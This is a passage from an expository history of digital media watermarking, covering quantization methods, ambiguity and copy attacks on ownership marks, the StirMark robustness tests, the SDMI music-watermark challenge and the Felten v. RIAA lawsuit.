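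The methods that Hartung and Kutter reviewed in 1999 show how quickly capacity falls as robustness rises:

| Where the mark sits | Highest rate, bits per second | Effect of compressing the film again |
|---|---|---|
| In the choice between near-identical codes in the compressed file | 8,000 | Destroys the mark |
| In chosen blocks that lose some of their fine detail | 400 | Causes many more errors |
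| In a pattern added to the compressed coefficients (Hartung and Girod) | 50 | Leaves the mark readable after standard processing |
| In a repeated pattern in the pixels (JAWS) | 35 to 50 | Leaves the mark readable down to 2 megabits per second |

They concluded that a robust mark could carry from a few bits to a few dozen bits per second. That was enough for most purposes, including the planned copy controls for DVDs, since an instruction such as "never copy" takes only a bit or two.

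### Rounding instead of adding

When a detector doesn't have the original picture, the picture itself acts as noise that makes any added pattern harder to detect. Chen and Wornell (2001), in *Quantization Index Modulation*, pointed out that the embedder has the picture and can therefore take this noise into account.

Their method relies on quantisation, which means rounding a number to the nearest of a set of allowed values. Suppose the allowed values for a 0 are the multiples of 8, and those for a 1 are the multiples of 8 plus 4:

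- for a 0: …, 16, 24, 32, …
- for a 1: …, 12, 20, 28, …

To hide a 0 in the value 21, the embedder rounds it to 24. To hide a 1, it rounds it to 20. The detector finds the allowed value nearest to the number it receives and reads the bit from that. The closest values that stand for different bits are 4 apart, so the detector reads the bit correctly as long as later changes move the number by less than 2. The detector does not need the original value. Spacing the allowed values further apart tolerates larger errors but changes the host more.

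Replacing the last bit of a pixel also avoids interference from the picture, but less efficiently. A general version of that method cuts the number line into cells, for example from 16 to 24, and puts two values in each cell, such as 18 for a 0 and 22 for a 1. Different bits are again 4 apart. The embedder has to stay inside the cell, so to write a 0 into 23 it must go down to 18, even though the 0 at 26 in the next cell is closer. Over many values, the average squared change is 9.3, compared with 5.3 for Chen and Wornell's method. They express this factor of 1.75 as an advantage of 2.43 decibels.

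In practice, the embedder shifts the grid of allowed values by a different pseudorandom amount for each number. Without the shifts, the marked values in the example would all be multiples of 4, and anyone who counted the values would easily notice the mark.

The gain over adding a pattern is largest when each bit has few pixels. In the simple scheme from the first section, with a brightness spread of 50 levels, a mark of one level and 100 pixels per bit, the picture adds noise of 50/√100 = 5 against a mark of 1. About 42% of the bits come out wrong, hardly better than guessing. Chen and Wornell instead correlate the 100 pixels with the key's pattern and round the average, a variant they call spread-transform dither modulation. With a step of about 3.5, each pixel typically changes by one level, as before, but the detector makes no errors unless later processing moves the average by more than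 0.87. Compression that disturbs each pixel independently by about two levels moves the average by about 0.2.

In Chen and Wornell's example, the picture is 1,000 times as powerful as the noise that later processing adds. Rounding then improves the signal-to-noise ratio at the detector by 28.8 decibels, a factor of about 750. This advantage disappears if the detector can subtract the original picture, as in the NEC tests, because the picture no longer interferes.

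A refinement called distortion compensation helps when the later noise is strong. The embedder might double the step to 16 but move each number only halfway to its allowed value. To hide a 0 in 21, it would move the number halfway to 16, giving 18.5. The average squared change is the same as with a step of 8, but the allowed values for different bits are 8 apart instead of 4. Because the marked numbers no longer sit exactly on the allowed values, some bits will come out wrong and the message needs an error-correcting code. For random noise with a bell-curve distribution, Chen and Wornell proved that with suitable codes this method can carry as many bits as any method could. A later paper, *On Distortion-Compensated Dither Modulation Data-Hiding with Repetition Coding*, calls the use of the embedder's knowledge of the host a turning point for the field.

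The method's main weakness is that the detector has to use the same step as the embedder. If someone brightens the picture by multiplying every value by 1.02, a 0 stored at 104 moves to 106.08. That is closer to 108, which stands for a 1, so the detector reads the wrong bit, even though few viewers would notice the change. Larger values are more fragile because the same percentage moves them further. Brightening barely affects a spread-spectrum mark. In the NEC scheme, the same change multiplies each extracted number by 1.02 and adds 0.2, and subtracting the list's average removes the 0.2.

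## 1996 to 2007: whether a hidden mark can prove ownership

The designers of robust marks mostly assumed that a mark which survived would settle who owned the picture. *Advanced Techniques for Dispute Resolving and Authorship Proofs on Digital Works* (2003), by Adelsbach and Sadeghi, describes the common belief that authors only had to hide their identity in each work before publishing it and later show that the mark was there. The early papers did not address what a judge should do if two people each found a mark in the same picture.

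In a 1996 IBM report, *Can invisible watermarks resolve rightful ownerships?*, Scott Craver, Nasir Memon, Boon-Lock Yeo and Minerva Yeung, of Northern Illinois University and IBM, showed that an impostor can produce evidence as good as the owner's without removing the owner's mark. Unless watermarking procedures became standard, they wrote, "anyone can claim ownership of any watermarked image". Their longer paper, *Resolving rightful ownerships with invisible watermarking techniques* (1998), limits the conclusion to "certain applications". The trick is usually called the ambiguity attack, though Craver's web page for the IBM report gives several names for it, including the inversion attack, the Craver attack and the "IBM attack".

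### The subtraction

Alice has an unpublished picture *I*. She adds her secret mark *A* and publishes *M* = *I* + *A*. Bob downloads *M*, makes up an arbitrary pattern *B*, subtracts it, and claims that the result, *F* = *M* − *B*, is his original.

Both marks are now in the published picture, so the judge checks the two originals for the marks. If Bob worked from Alice's published picture, her mark should be in his original and his should be missing from hers. The table shows why this test fails, using the eight pixels and the pattern from the second method of 1994.

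| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's original, *I* | 120 | 123 | 121 | 122 | 118 | 121 | 120 | 119 |
| Alice's mark, *A* | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Published picture, *M* | 121 | 124 | 122 | 121 | 119 | 120 | 119 | 118 |
| Bob's mark, *B* | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Bob's "original", *F* | 120 | 125 | 121 | 120 | 120 | 121 | 118 | 119 |
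| *I* − *F* | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |

To look for Bob's mark in Alice's original, the judge subtracts Bob's original from it, multiplies the differences by Bob's pattern and averages the products. They are 0, 2, 0, 2, 2, 0, 2 and 0, which average 1, the full strength of the mark. To look for Alice's mark in Bob's original, the judge reverses the signs in the last row, multiplies by her pattern and again gets an average of 1. Each mark also scores 1 in the published picture, so all four results are identical and the judge cannot tell who came first.

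Bob's test on Alice's original examines *I* − *F* = *B* − *A*, which contains *B* at full strength. Alice's test on Bob's claimed original examines *A* − *B*, which contains *A* at full strength. The two patterns interfere little or not at all with each other's tests, because the products of their values sum to exactly zero in the table and close to zero for two random patterns in a real picture. Bob never saw Alice's original, and his looks as good as her published picture because his pattern is just as faint as hers.

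Stronger watermarking doesn't help Alice, because her original differs only slightly from the published picture, and a robust detector that finds Bob's mark in one will also find it in the other. The NEC scheme embeds marks by multiplying instead of adding, so Bob creates his original by dividing instead of subtracting. The list that the detector extracts from Alice's original is then roughly Bob's list minus hers, and his mark scores about 1,000/√2,000, or 22. The one-in-a-billion odds for a score of 6 don't apply, because they assumed that the extracted list was unrelated to the mark under test, and Bob used his mark to make his original.

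Ratakonda, Dugad and Ahuja, in *Digital Image Watermarking* (1998), attributed the problem to how much the claimant can choose. Bob can choose every pixel of an "original", whereas he can choose only one number if the detector accepts nothing but a seed for a standard random-number generator. They recommended detectors that accept only a seed. Leaving out the original isn't enough by itself, though. Craver's group also defeated Pitas's method, which needs no original, by choosing a mark that the picture already contained. Bob could, for instance, put mostly bright pixels in one of the method's two sets and mostly dark pixels in the other. Researchers later attacked watermarks in neural networks in much the same way.

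Ratakonda and colleagues argued that a mark can establish ownership if nobody can erase it without visibly damaging the picture and the owner holds a copy in which nobody else can show a mark. The logic seems right, provided the owner gives out only marked copies. But they thought Bob had almost no chance of finding a seed that works, and the size of that chance became the main issue in the following years.

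### Tying the mark to the original

Craver's group proposed a repair based on a one-way hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string. Anyone can compute the string from the file, but finding a file that gives a chosen string is infeasible. Alice hashes her original and uses the string to seed the generator that produces her pattern. The judge repeats the calculation and accepts her mark only if the pattern matches.

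Bob's simple method no longer works. If he picks *B* first and computes *F* = *M* − *B*, the judge hashes *F* and gets a different pattern, unrelated to *B*. Bob can try subtracting that pattern instead, but this changes his original and its hash, so he needs yet another pattern.

Others tried similar designs, including Qiao and Nahrstedt, who produced marks for audio and video by encrypting the original. Adelsbach, Katzenbeisser and Veith reported in *Watermarking Schemes Provably Secure Against Copy and Ambiguity Attacks* (2003) that Qiao and Nahrstedt's security proof was flawed and that Ramkumar and Akansu had broken the designs of Craver's group in 1999.

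The general weakness is that Bob can find a matching pattern by trial and error, without reversing the hash. He chooses a fake original, a name and a key, computes the pattern they produce, and checks whether the detector finds it in the published picture. If it doesn't, he changes the key and tries again. Every detector gives some false alarms, and if the probability of one is *p*, Bob needs about 1/*p* tries. *On the Possibility of Non-invertible Watermarking Schemes* (Li and Chang, 2004) gives 2⁻¹⁰ as an example of a high false-alarm rate, at which Bob would need about a thousand tries.

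In the NEC scheme, a score of 6 goes with a false-alarm rate of one in a billion, which is low enough to prevent honest mistakes but offers little protection against someone searching for a false match. Each try means generating and multiplying about a thousand numbers, so a billion tries would take an ordinary computer today perhaps a few hours. To force Bob into about 2⁸⁰ tries, more than any realistic attacker could make, Alice would have to raise the threshold to a little over 10. By the formula in the previous section, her mark would then survive noise about three times its own strength instead of five. That loss is tolerable, but she has to accept it in advance.

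Sencar and Memon concluded that the false-positive rates and robustness of the best methods raised doubts about using watermarks to prove ownership. Memon was one of the four who had described the attack in 1996. They proposed embedding several marks instead of one, while limiting the total change to the picture, so that Bob would have to match more than one pattern by luck.

### A proof, and its price

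Li and Chang proved that a mark can resist Bob without help from an outside party, at least for large enough works. By 2004 many researchers had suspected that this was impossible. In Li and Chang's scheme, Alice picks a short random key, and a cryptographic generator stretches it into a long pattern of pluses and minuses. The judge accepts a pattern only from someone who supplies the key that generates it. For a work with *n* values the key has √*n* bits, so only 2^√*n* of the 2ⁿ possible patterns are acceptable. If *n* is large, a work without a deliberate mark will almost certainly contain none of them.

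Alice's own pattern is in the published work, so the proof has to show that Bob can't find that one either. Suppose Bob had a fast program that often found an acceptable mark in marked works. Someone could then test the generator by hiding a pattern in a random work and running the program. If the pattern came from the generator, the program would often succeed. If it came from coin flips, there would be almost nothing acceptable to find, and the program would fail. Bob's program could therefore distinguish the generator's output from true randomness. For the generator that Li and Chang chose, that would mean it was also feasible to factor very large numbers, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

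Alice's key in this scheme is unrelated to her picture. Li and Chang pointed out that a mark therefore doesn't need to be derived from the original, although most people working on the problem believed it did.

But "large enough" can mean very large. Their example uses a mark with a strength of 1% of the spread of the picture's values, and a detection threshold at half that strength. With a million values, an unrelated key then passes about once in 3.5 million tries, so Bob can find one by searching. The example's own formulas give √*n* bits of key and a false-alarm rate of roughly e^(−*n*/80,000), so a work must have about three billion values before it is unlikely to contain an acceptable mark by chance. A film has that many, but an ordinary photograph doesn't. A 128-bit key with a modern generator would bring the requirement below ten million, about the size of a phone picture, so the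 idea is more practical than the example suggests. Li and Memon (2007), in *Practical Security of Non-Invertible Watermarking Schemes*, also observed that the proof's constraints on its parameters needed further analysis before it could be relied on in practice.

### Signatures, registries and timestamps

Adelsbach, Katzenbeisser and Veith used a trusted third party instead. Alice sends it her original, her name and her key, and it returns a cryptographic signature covering all three. Her mark consists of her name and the signature. A judge accepts the mark only if the detector finds it and the signature is valid, so a chance match doesn't help Bob unless he can also forge a signature. They proved this by showing that any successful attack could be used to forge a signature.

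The scheme needs a watermark that can carry many bits. Secure signatures at the time were several thousand bits long, according to Adelsbach and colleagues, and some robust marks could carry only a few bits. Signatures of 512 bits are common now, but most robust image marks still can't hold that many.

The proof also assumes that Bob can't ask for signatures himself. In practice he may be a photographer with pictures of his own, and the third party can't tell which requests are honest. He could submit fake originals until he got a signed mark that the detector happened to find in Alice's picture. The false-alarm rate would then matter as much as before. Adelsbach and colleagues suggested that the third party keep a database of everything submitted and refuse to sign anything that looks like an earlier entry. Bob's fake looks almost exactly like Alice's picture, so the third party would refuse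 to sign it.

Such a registry has to recognise similar pictures reliably, which is what fingerprints are designed to do. Once it exists, the entry and its date provide most of the proof of ownership that the watermark was meant to provide.

Adelsbach and Sadeghi went further and advised using a timestamping service to settle who came first. Before publishing, Alice sends the service a hash of her original, and the service signs it together with the date. In a design by Haber and Stornetta, the service also links its timestamps together, which makes them hard to backdate. Suppose Alice gets her timestamp on 1 March and publishes on 10 March. Bob starts from the published picture, so he can't have a timestamp from before 10 March. His subtraction still puts his mark into her original, but the judge can ignore it. With timestamps, the mark doesn't need to be non-invertible.

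Timestamping works only if Alice does it before she publishes. Otherwise, Bob can timestamp his fake and have better evidence in court than she does. But the law generally gives copyright to whoever created the work, whether or not they kept good records.

Adelsbach and Sadeghi say a claimant should show that they created an original, that the disputed work is similar to it, and that their original is older than the rival's. A watermark can help show similarity. As evidence of creation, they suggest a tamper-resistant camera that signs its pictures, or the source files and editing steps behind a digital work. Most schemes asked only for evidence that the claimant had an original. This leads to what they call the conclusiveness problem, where two people who both stole a picture take each other to court and the procedure may pick the earlier thief. The loser can then refuse to pay compensation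 by arguing that the winner stole it too.

To prove to a judge that her mark is present, Alice normally has to hand over the mark and the key, and sometimes the original. Anyone who has these can remove the mark from other copies. To avoid this, researchers proposed zero-knowledge detection, a cryptographic protocol in which Alice commits to her mark, key and original, then proves that the mark is in the disputed picture without revealing any of them. If both sides prove that their marks are present, the one with the older timestamp wins. Adelsbach and Sadeghi knew of only one detection protocol that met their definition, which they had designed themselves.

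### Moving a genuine mark

The ambiguity attack produces a false mark in a real work. In *Watermark copy attack*, Kutter, Voloshynovskyy and Herrigel (2000) instead put a real mark on a different work. They estimated the mark by filtering the marked picture, adapted the estimate to a second picture and added it there. The attack requires neither the key nor knowledge of the watermarking method, and it worked very well on commercial and non-commercial systems.

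In the simple additive scheme, a smoothing filter removes most of the faint pattern along with some fine detail. Subtracting the smoothed picture from the marked one leaves a rough copy of the pattern. In the million-pixel example from the first section, even a copy that captures only 30% of the pattern scores six times the noise.

Bob can use this to frame people. If a film studio puts tracing marks in its reviewers' copies, he can copy one reviewer's mark onto a film that the reviewer never received. An owner's mark is also weaker evidence of ownership if strangers can add it.

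The obvious defence is to tie each mark to one work. Adelsbach and colleagues' signature covers the original, so it doesn't match when Bob moves the mark to another picture. But the judge needs Alice's original to check this, because embedding changes the bytes that the signature covers. In their 2002 textbook on watermarking, Cox, Miller and Bloom suggested signing only the visually important parts of a picture, but Adelsbach and colleagues objected that this leaves room for attacks. In *Hybrid Robust Watermarking Resistant Against Copy Attack* (2002), Deguillaume, Voloshynovskiy and Pun combined a robust mark with a fragile one. But ordinary compression may also break the fragile mark, so a broken one is weak evidence that anyone moved the robust mark.

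### What a claimant can still use a mark for

If Alice can show that she fixed her key before the dispute, that chance matches are too rare to find by searching, and that nobody transferred the mark from another file, finding it is good evidence that the disputed file derives from her marked copy. It doesn't show that she made the picture or owns the rights to it. For most photographs, the mark may add little evidence even of copying, since anyone can see that a cropped version matches the original. A mark is more useful where two people working independently would produce the same thing.

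Court cases that depended on a hidden mark in a media file are hard to find, and none seems to have awarded ownership because of one. The closest case came much later and concerned song lyrics. The website Genius suspected that Google was showing its transcriptions in search results, which was hard to prove because every correct transcription of a song has the same words. The Next Web's *Genius loses lyric-scraping lawsuit against Google* (2020) describes how Genius mixed curly and straight apostrophes in a fixed sequence that spelled "red handed" in Morse code. Genius found the pattern in Google's results and sued Google and LyricFind, the company that supplied the lyrics.

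People disagreed about what the apostrophes proved. Techdirt's *Judge Tosses Out Genius' Laughable Lawsuit Against Google Over Licensed Lyric Copying* argued that the facts didn't support the claim that Google had copied Genius, since many sites license the same lyrics. Genius said in its complaint that LyricFind had copied the lyrics and then licensed them to Google. A mark like this can show where a text came from, but not who copied it or how many parties passed it on.

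A federal judge dismissed the suit in August 2020, and the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Genius Media Group Inc. v. Google LLC* (2022). The courts never had to decide whether the copying had happened, because at that stage judges take the plaintiff's factual allegations as true. Genius had sued for breach of contract and unfair competition, but the court held that these were really complaints about copying, which only federal copyright law governs. Genius couldn't sue for copyright infringement instead, because it was displaying the lyrics under licence from music publishers. Bloomberg's *Google's Escape From Genius Lyrics Copying Suit Affirmed* (2022) took the ruling to mean that others can generally copy a transcription without the compiler's permission if the compiler doesn't own the copyright.

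## 1998 to 2001: removing marks, and the music industry's public challenge

The ownership dispute rested on the assumption that a mark would still be in the picture when a judge looked for it. In *Attacks on Copyright Marking Systems*, Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1998) of the University of Cambridge tested marks from companies and from the research literature, and broke most of them. They modelled their work on cryptography, where researchers had proposed ciphers, broken them and proposed better ones until they developed a theory of strong ciphers. They expected watermarking to mature in the same way.

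In June 1997 the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry (IFPI), which represents record companies, had already asked for proposals for a mark that would provide evidence against pirates, track broadcasts and control copying. The mark could not cause any audible loss of quality, and it had to carry 20 bits per second, whatever the music. A detector had to recover it after two conversions to analogue sound and back, MPEG compression, added noise, tone controls that change some frequencies by up to 15 decibels, a steady compression or expansion of 10%, and the embedding of a second mark by the same system. There also had to be no other way to remove the mark that left the recording usable. A laboratory can test most of these requirements, but the last one covers any attack that someone might devise.

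### Losing alignment

The Cambridge group's first attack on audio watermarks, called jitter, dropped or repeated single samples at irregular points, about one in every 500. After some filtering, the change was almost impossible to hear, even in classical music. A refined version altered up to one sample in 50 of a speech recording with no perceptible effect.

Jitter works because a spread-spectrum detector multiplies each sample by the corresponding entry in the secret pattern, so the samples and the pattern must be aligned. The seven-bit sequence in the earlier example scores 7 when lined up with itself and −1 when shifted by one place. In a long recording, a misaligned mark scores close to zero, however strong it is.

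If the whole recording has shifted by the same amount, the detector can try every starting point until the score jumps. With jitter, no single starting point is right for the whole recording. Dugelay and Petitcolas point out in *Possible counter-attacks against random geometric distortions* that removing one value from the middle of a sequence cuts the best possible score to about half. If one sample is missing from every 500, a second of CD-quality sound falls into 88 stretches with 88 different offsets, and any one alignment catches about 1/88 of the mark. Spread spectrum resists random noise well because the noise averages out over thousands of samples, but timing errors don't average out.

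### StirMark

Marks in pictures had the same weakness. Petitcolas and colleagues found that many systems could survive rotation, resizing or JPEG compression one at a time but not in combination. They wrote a program, StirMark, that imitates what happens when someone prints a picture on a good printer and scans the print. It stretches, shears, shifts and rotates the picture by random amounts too small to notice and adds a small, smooth error to the brightness. A stronger setting also bends the picture slightly, most in the middle, and finishes with moderate JPEG compression. A single pass leaves a photograph looking practically unchanged, though the damage begins to show after several.

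This was enough to disrupt most of the marking systems on the market. StirMark could remove marks made by PictureMarc, the Digimarc product bundled with Photoshop. SysCoP, from the Fraunhofer Institute, failed an even simpler test, in which the researchers deleted some columns of pixels and duplicated others. According to the paper, its attacks also defeated, or exposed serious limitations in, the commercial programs SureSign and EIKONAmark and an algorithm from the Swiss university EPFL.

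The NEC method was the strongest of the academic designs. Its mark in a photograph of King's College Chapel scored 21.08 before StirMark and 3.74 afterwards, below the detection threshold of about 6. An unmarked picture would score that high only about once in 11,000 tries, so a trace of the mark probably remained. But if the owner lowered the threshold enough to detect it, an impostor could find a matching pattern of their own after about 11,000 tries.

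Tiny movements can obscure the NEC mark because each of its numbers is stored in a wave pattern that spans the whole picture. If a pattern has 30 half-waves across 256 pixels, moving the picture by one pixel shifts the wave by about a ninth of a half-wave. That can change the pattern's coefficient by roughly a third, while the mark changed it by only a tenth. An owner with the original could undo a simple stretch before checking for the mark, but bending that varies from place to place is much harder to reverse.

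One attack cut a marked picture into small tiles that a web browser displays side by side. The pixels are unchanged, so the viewer sees the original, but an automatic search for stolen pictures finds only fragments too small to hold a readable mark. Another attack, which an anonymous author had posted online in August 1997, exploited Digimarc's PictureMarc software. Its passwords had two digits, and anyone who bypassed the password check could mark pictures in another customer's name or replace an existing mark. Even a Digimarc mark that survived was therefore poor evidence of who had put it there.

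Echo hiding, a method for marking sound, was the one serious exception. It stores each bit in the delay of an echo that follows the original sound too closely to be heard. Jitter hardly affects it, so the group needed a separate attack that estimated the echoes and cancelled them.

Petitcolas and colleagues suggested treating any image mark that fails StirMark's default settings as unacceptably easy to break. They concluded that no system could meet all of the IFPI's requirements, because one robust enough would carry far fewer than 20 bits per second. They didn't think this was a reason to abandon the field, since most uses need much less than the IFPI wanted. A mark for monitoring radio broadcasts, for instance, only has to survive the distortions of ordinary transmission.

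### Finding the mark again

StirMark became the usual test for image marks, and Petitcolas and Anderson (1999) proposed a common benchmark made up of attacks that any system should survive, in *Evaluation of copyright marking systems*. Most later fixes tried to restore alignment before looking for the mark, an approach known as resynchronisation.

An owner who has kept the original can compare it with the suspect copy. Davoine and colleagues divided the original into a mesh of triangles, matched each triangle to its counterpart in the copy and moved the copy's triangles back into place. This worked well for small distortions but not for large local ones, and it could not be used without the original.

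For blind detection, Kutter proposed setting part of the mark to known values that a detector could search for, which left less capacity for the message. He also proposed embedding the whole mark several times at fixed distances. The copies move together when someone rotates or stretches the picture, so a detector can work out the change from their new positions. Hartung, Su and Girod searched block by block instead. Bending a picture moves distant parts in different ways, but the movement within a small block is close to a simple shift, stretch or rotation, because stronger distortion would be visible.

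Searching more alignments takes more computation and, like testing more keys, creates more chances of a false match. To compensate, the owner has to raise the detection threshold, which makes the mark less robust. Attackers can also target alignment signals. *Security Analysis of the audiowmark Scheme*, by Guo, Lin and colleagues, lists predictable synchronisation frames among the weaknesses of a present-day open-source audio mark.

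Dugelay and Petitcolas show an example in which a 32-bit message survived StirMark, a mirror flip and a three-degree rotation, and the detector read it without the original image. *Attacks on Digital Watermarks* (2001) reports that the best image methods were by then doing well against StirMark, but cautions against reading much into this, because the program does not model how a mark was made and so poses little threat to sophisticated schemes. An attacker who studies a particular mark can do better than a general tool.

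### When every player has a detector

Only the owner looks for the marks described so far, but the film industry wanted DVDs to carry a mark that every home machine would detect and act on. This meant relying on manufacturers, which had already proved difficult. In the 1980s Sony and Philips put a copy-control flag in the header of digital audio recordings so that people could copy a CD to tape but not copy the tape. The scheme failed because some manufacturers' machines ignored the flag.

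The DVD proposals moved the flag into the picture, using the "never copy" and "copy once only" marks already described. When a compliant recorder copied a "copy once only" broadcast, it would change the mark in the copy to "never copy". *Copy Protection for DVD Video*, by Bloom, Cox and colleagues, describes a system that combined watermarking with encryption between devices and a separate measure against copying to VHS tape.

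Buyers would therefore own the detector, and those with recorders would also own a device that could alter marks. A copyright owner who checks suspect files in private can keep the key secret, but here every machine has to contain whatever it needs to find the mark. Someone who takes one apart may learn the secret for all of them, and Petitcolas and colleagues considered making consumer electronics tamper-resistant a notoriously unsolved problem.

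Even a perfectly sealed player reveals information, because it plays or records some files and refuses others. Ingemar Cox of the NEC group and Jean-Paul Linnartz, both of whom had co-written the DVD paper, were among those who studied this weakness. Near the detector's threshold, a small change to a file can switch the player's response, and the direction of the switch shows whether the change matched the secret pattern or opposed it. A pattern of pluses and minuses across a million pixels has 2^1,000,000 possibilities, far too many to guess, but an attacker can learn it one pixel at a time from about a million answers. A machine giving one answer per second would supply them in under two weeks.

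Petitcolas and colleagues mentioned two countermeasures, making the detector's answers partly random or making each answer slow to compute, but found neither satisfactory without tamper-resistant hardware. A better solution would be a mark that anyone could read but only the owner could remove, much as anyone can check a digital signature but only the holder of the private key can produce one. Nobody knew how to make such a mark. Without one, they wrote, a DVD system would have to depend on tamper-resistant machines or send its files to a central service for reading.

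### The SDMI challenge

The record companies went ahead with a similar plan for music. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) helped form the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of more than 180 music, electronics and computer companies. SDMI wanted portable players and other devices to screen the music that people loaded onto them. As outside researchers understood the plan, a robust mark would identify a protected song, and a fragile mark would break if anyone compressed it, as people did when they shared songs online. A device would refuse a song that had the robust mark but not the fragile one. It would have to accept songs with no mark, since existing CDs had none, so a pirate could get past the screen by removing the robust mark.

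In September 2000 SDMI published an open letter inviting the public to "attack the proposed technologies" and "crack them". The contest lasted about three weeks and covered six technologies, labelled A to F, of which A, B, C and F were watermarks. SDMI offered $10,000 for each technology, to be shared among those who broke it, provided that they signed over their rights and kept the details secret. A team from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, led by the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, entered and gave up the money so that it could publish. The team included Scott Craver, one of the four people who had described the ambiguity attack in 1996.

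For each watermark, the team received three two-minute recordings, which were a song without the mark, the same song with it, and a second marked song. The task was to make the mark in the second song undetectable without spoiling the sound. A web page called the oracle tested uploaded files and reported the result. The team saw no documentation, embedding software or detector. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Craver, McGregor and colleagues argue that a real pirate would have had more to work with, including unlimited time. That is probably right, although the team was greatly helped by the matched pair of marked and unmarked songs, which a pirate would have had to find, perhaps by comparing an old release with a new one.

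The oracle accepted the team's attacks on all four marks.

| Mark | Where the team found it | What the attack showed |
|---|---|---|
| A | In pairs of very short echoes, following a repeating pattern | The mark changed different songs in similar enough ways that a comparison of one pair helped to erase it from another song |
| B | In narrow gaps cut at certain frequencies | Filling the gaps hid the mark |
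| C | In short bursts of sound near one frequency | A filter or a slight change of pitch was enough |
| F | Not identified | The detector lost the mark when the timing wandered by less than a thousandth of a second |

Mark C had much the same flaw as Hembrooke's 1954 system, which anyone could erase by filtering out one band of sound. The attack on F was similar to jitter but gentler. The team learned enough about A to search for patents and found one that seemed to describe the scheme. It belonged to a company that had become part of Verance, the firm that sold audio marks to the music business. The method was therefore already public, so its security had to depend on the key. The team had worked out what looked like a large part of that key, the pattern of delays, from the recordings alone.

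The other two technologies were meant to stop people from separating a song from its album. Technology D added a very short, quiet track to each CD, calculated from the disc's table of contents. The oracle for D was broken and rejected even the correct examples that SDMI had supplied. The team still found that the track seemed to hold only 16 bits, repeated five times. That would allow at most 65,536 different tracks, few enough to fit on a single CD. The team didn't attempt E, for which SDMI had provided no recordings.

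### What counted as a break

SDMI announced in November 2000 that three of the six technologies had survived 447 submissions. According to BetaNews' *SDMI Says At Least Three Technologies Survived Hacker Test* (2000), SDMI's executive director, Leonardo Chiariglione, said that entrants had broken two others and that the sixth technology's owner had withdrawn it. He added that the judges could not repeat one of the two successful attacks on other music.

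The two sides applied different tests. Besides the oracle, SDMI required that expert listeners find the sound acceptable, that the attack work on three different songs, and that the attacker document it. Salon's *SDMI* (2000) reports that at least one attack on each of the three watermarks still in the contest had passed the oracle. An attack on Verance's mark then failed the listening test by two votes to one. An attack on a mark from Blue Spike, a rival firm, failed because it did not work on all three songs. Blue Spike's founder, Scott Moskowitz, himself doubted that the tests proved a system secure. SDMI eventually paid two entrants $5,000 each for breaking the same technology, according to HITS Daily Double's *Winners Given Choice Between $5,000 Cash Or Chance To Appear In Matrix*.

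SDMI's concern about sound quality was reasonable, since anyone can destroy a mark by ruining the music. The team's evidence is strongest for C, because the attacked recordings also passed SDMI's expert listeners. For the others, the researchers conceded that people still disagreed about the damage, and said they could reduce it with more recordings to study. But a listening panel seems too strict a test for deciding whether to put a mark into millions of devices. People who swap compressed songs already accept some loss of quality, and a single pirate with a good attack can supply all of them.

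### The letter and the lawsuit

The team wrote up its results for the April 2001 Information Hiding Workshop in Pittsburgh, and Felten sent Verance an advance copy at the company's request. Verance's chief technology officer, Joseph Winograd, objected to the detailed measurements, which he thought would mainly help people defeat the technology. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *First Amended Felten Complaint* (2001), which gives the researchers' side, he later asked for 25 changes, more than half of them about technologies that were apparently not Verance's.

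On 9 April Matthew Oppenheim, an RIAA executive and SDMI's secretary, wrote to Felten and sent copies to Princeton and the US Navy laboratory where the workshop's programme chair worked. In the letter, *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter* (2001), he explained that Verance's mark was already in commercial use, on DVD-Audio discs among other products, and argued that the contest's terms had allowed people to attack only the sample files. He warned that Felten's group might face legal action if it published the results, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law that restricts tools for getting around copy protection. He asked the team to withdraw the paper and have the workshop's copies destroyed.

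The programme chair first refused to allow the talk without an agreement between the parties, but the programme committee overruled him two days before the talk was due. The authors withdrew anyway. On 26 April Felten read his statement *Reading Between the Lines* (2001), which blames the withdrawal on threats of legal action against the authors, the organisers and their employers. The same day, Oppenheim announced that SDMI had never intended to sue.

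In June the researchers, backed by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, asked a federal court in New Jersey to declare that they could publish. In its *Memorandum in Support of Its Motion to Dismiss* (2001), the RIAA conceded that the letter was "far too strong and threatening". It said that it had no objection to publication, and that SDMI had wanted to protect the trade secrets of companies that had entered their technologies at SDMI's request. Verance also promised not to sue, but called the researchers' claim that they had defeated the technologies "false and misleading".

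Felten presented the paper at the USENIX Security Symposium in Washington in August 2001. According to The Register, he said that the marks had been remarkably easy to attack and that using watermarks to control access to music had been a mistake from the start. He saw some use for fragile marks in detecting tampering.

Judge Garrett Brown of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey dismissed the suit in November. The *Final Hearing Transcript, Felten v. RIAA* (2001) records that he found no live dispute, because the defendants had promised not to sue over the papers and the researchers had already published them. The researchers pointed to the prosecution of Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer whom the government accused of helping to sell software that removed restrictions from e-books. Brown saw a clear difference between his case and scientists publishing their research.

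Fearing a lawsuit, Min Wu, a member of the team, had already removed the chapter on the SDMI attacks from the online version of her doctoral dissertation and delayed publishing the dissertation as a book. In February 2002 the researchers decided not to appeal, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002). They cited the government's statement that the DMCA does not apply to scientists studying access controls. No court had ruled on whether publishing an attack on a watermark could break the law.

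## 2001 to 2016: where media watermarks found use, and the doubts about them

After StirMark and the SDMI challenge, designers built marks that passed the known tests. In *Why Watermarking is Nonsense* (2002), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued that these newer schemes had created "an illusion of progress". They protected all versions that differed only slightly from the marked picture, but a pirate can use any version that people still value, and many of those differ from it much more.

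The simple scheme from the first section survives heavy noise but not a small shift. Suppose a picture has a million pixels, a brightness spread of 50 levels and a mark of one level. Adding random noise of 50 levels to every pixel ruins the picture, yet the mark still scores 14 times the background noise in the score. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel, which nobody would notice, brings the score to about zero. By 2002 designers knew about shifts and had ways to find the alignment again, but Herley objected that their tests covered only the changes they had thought of.

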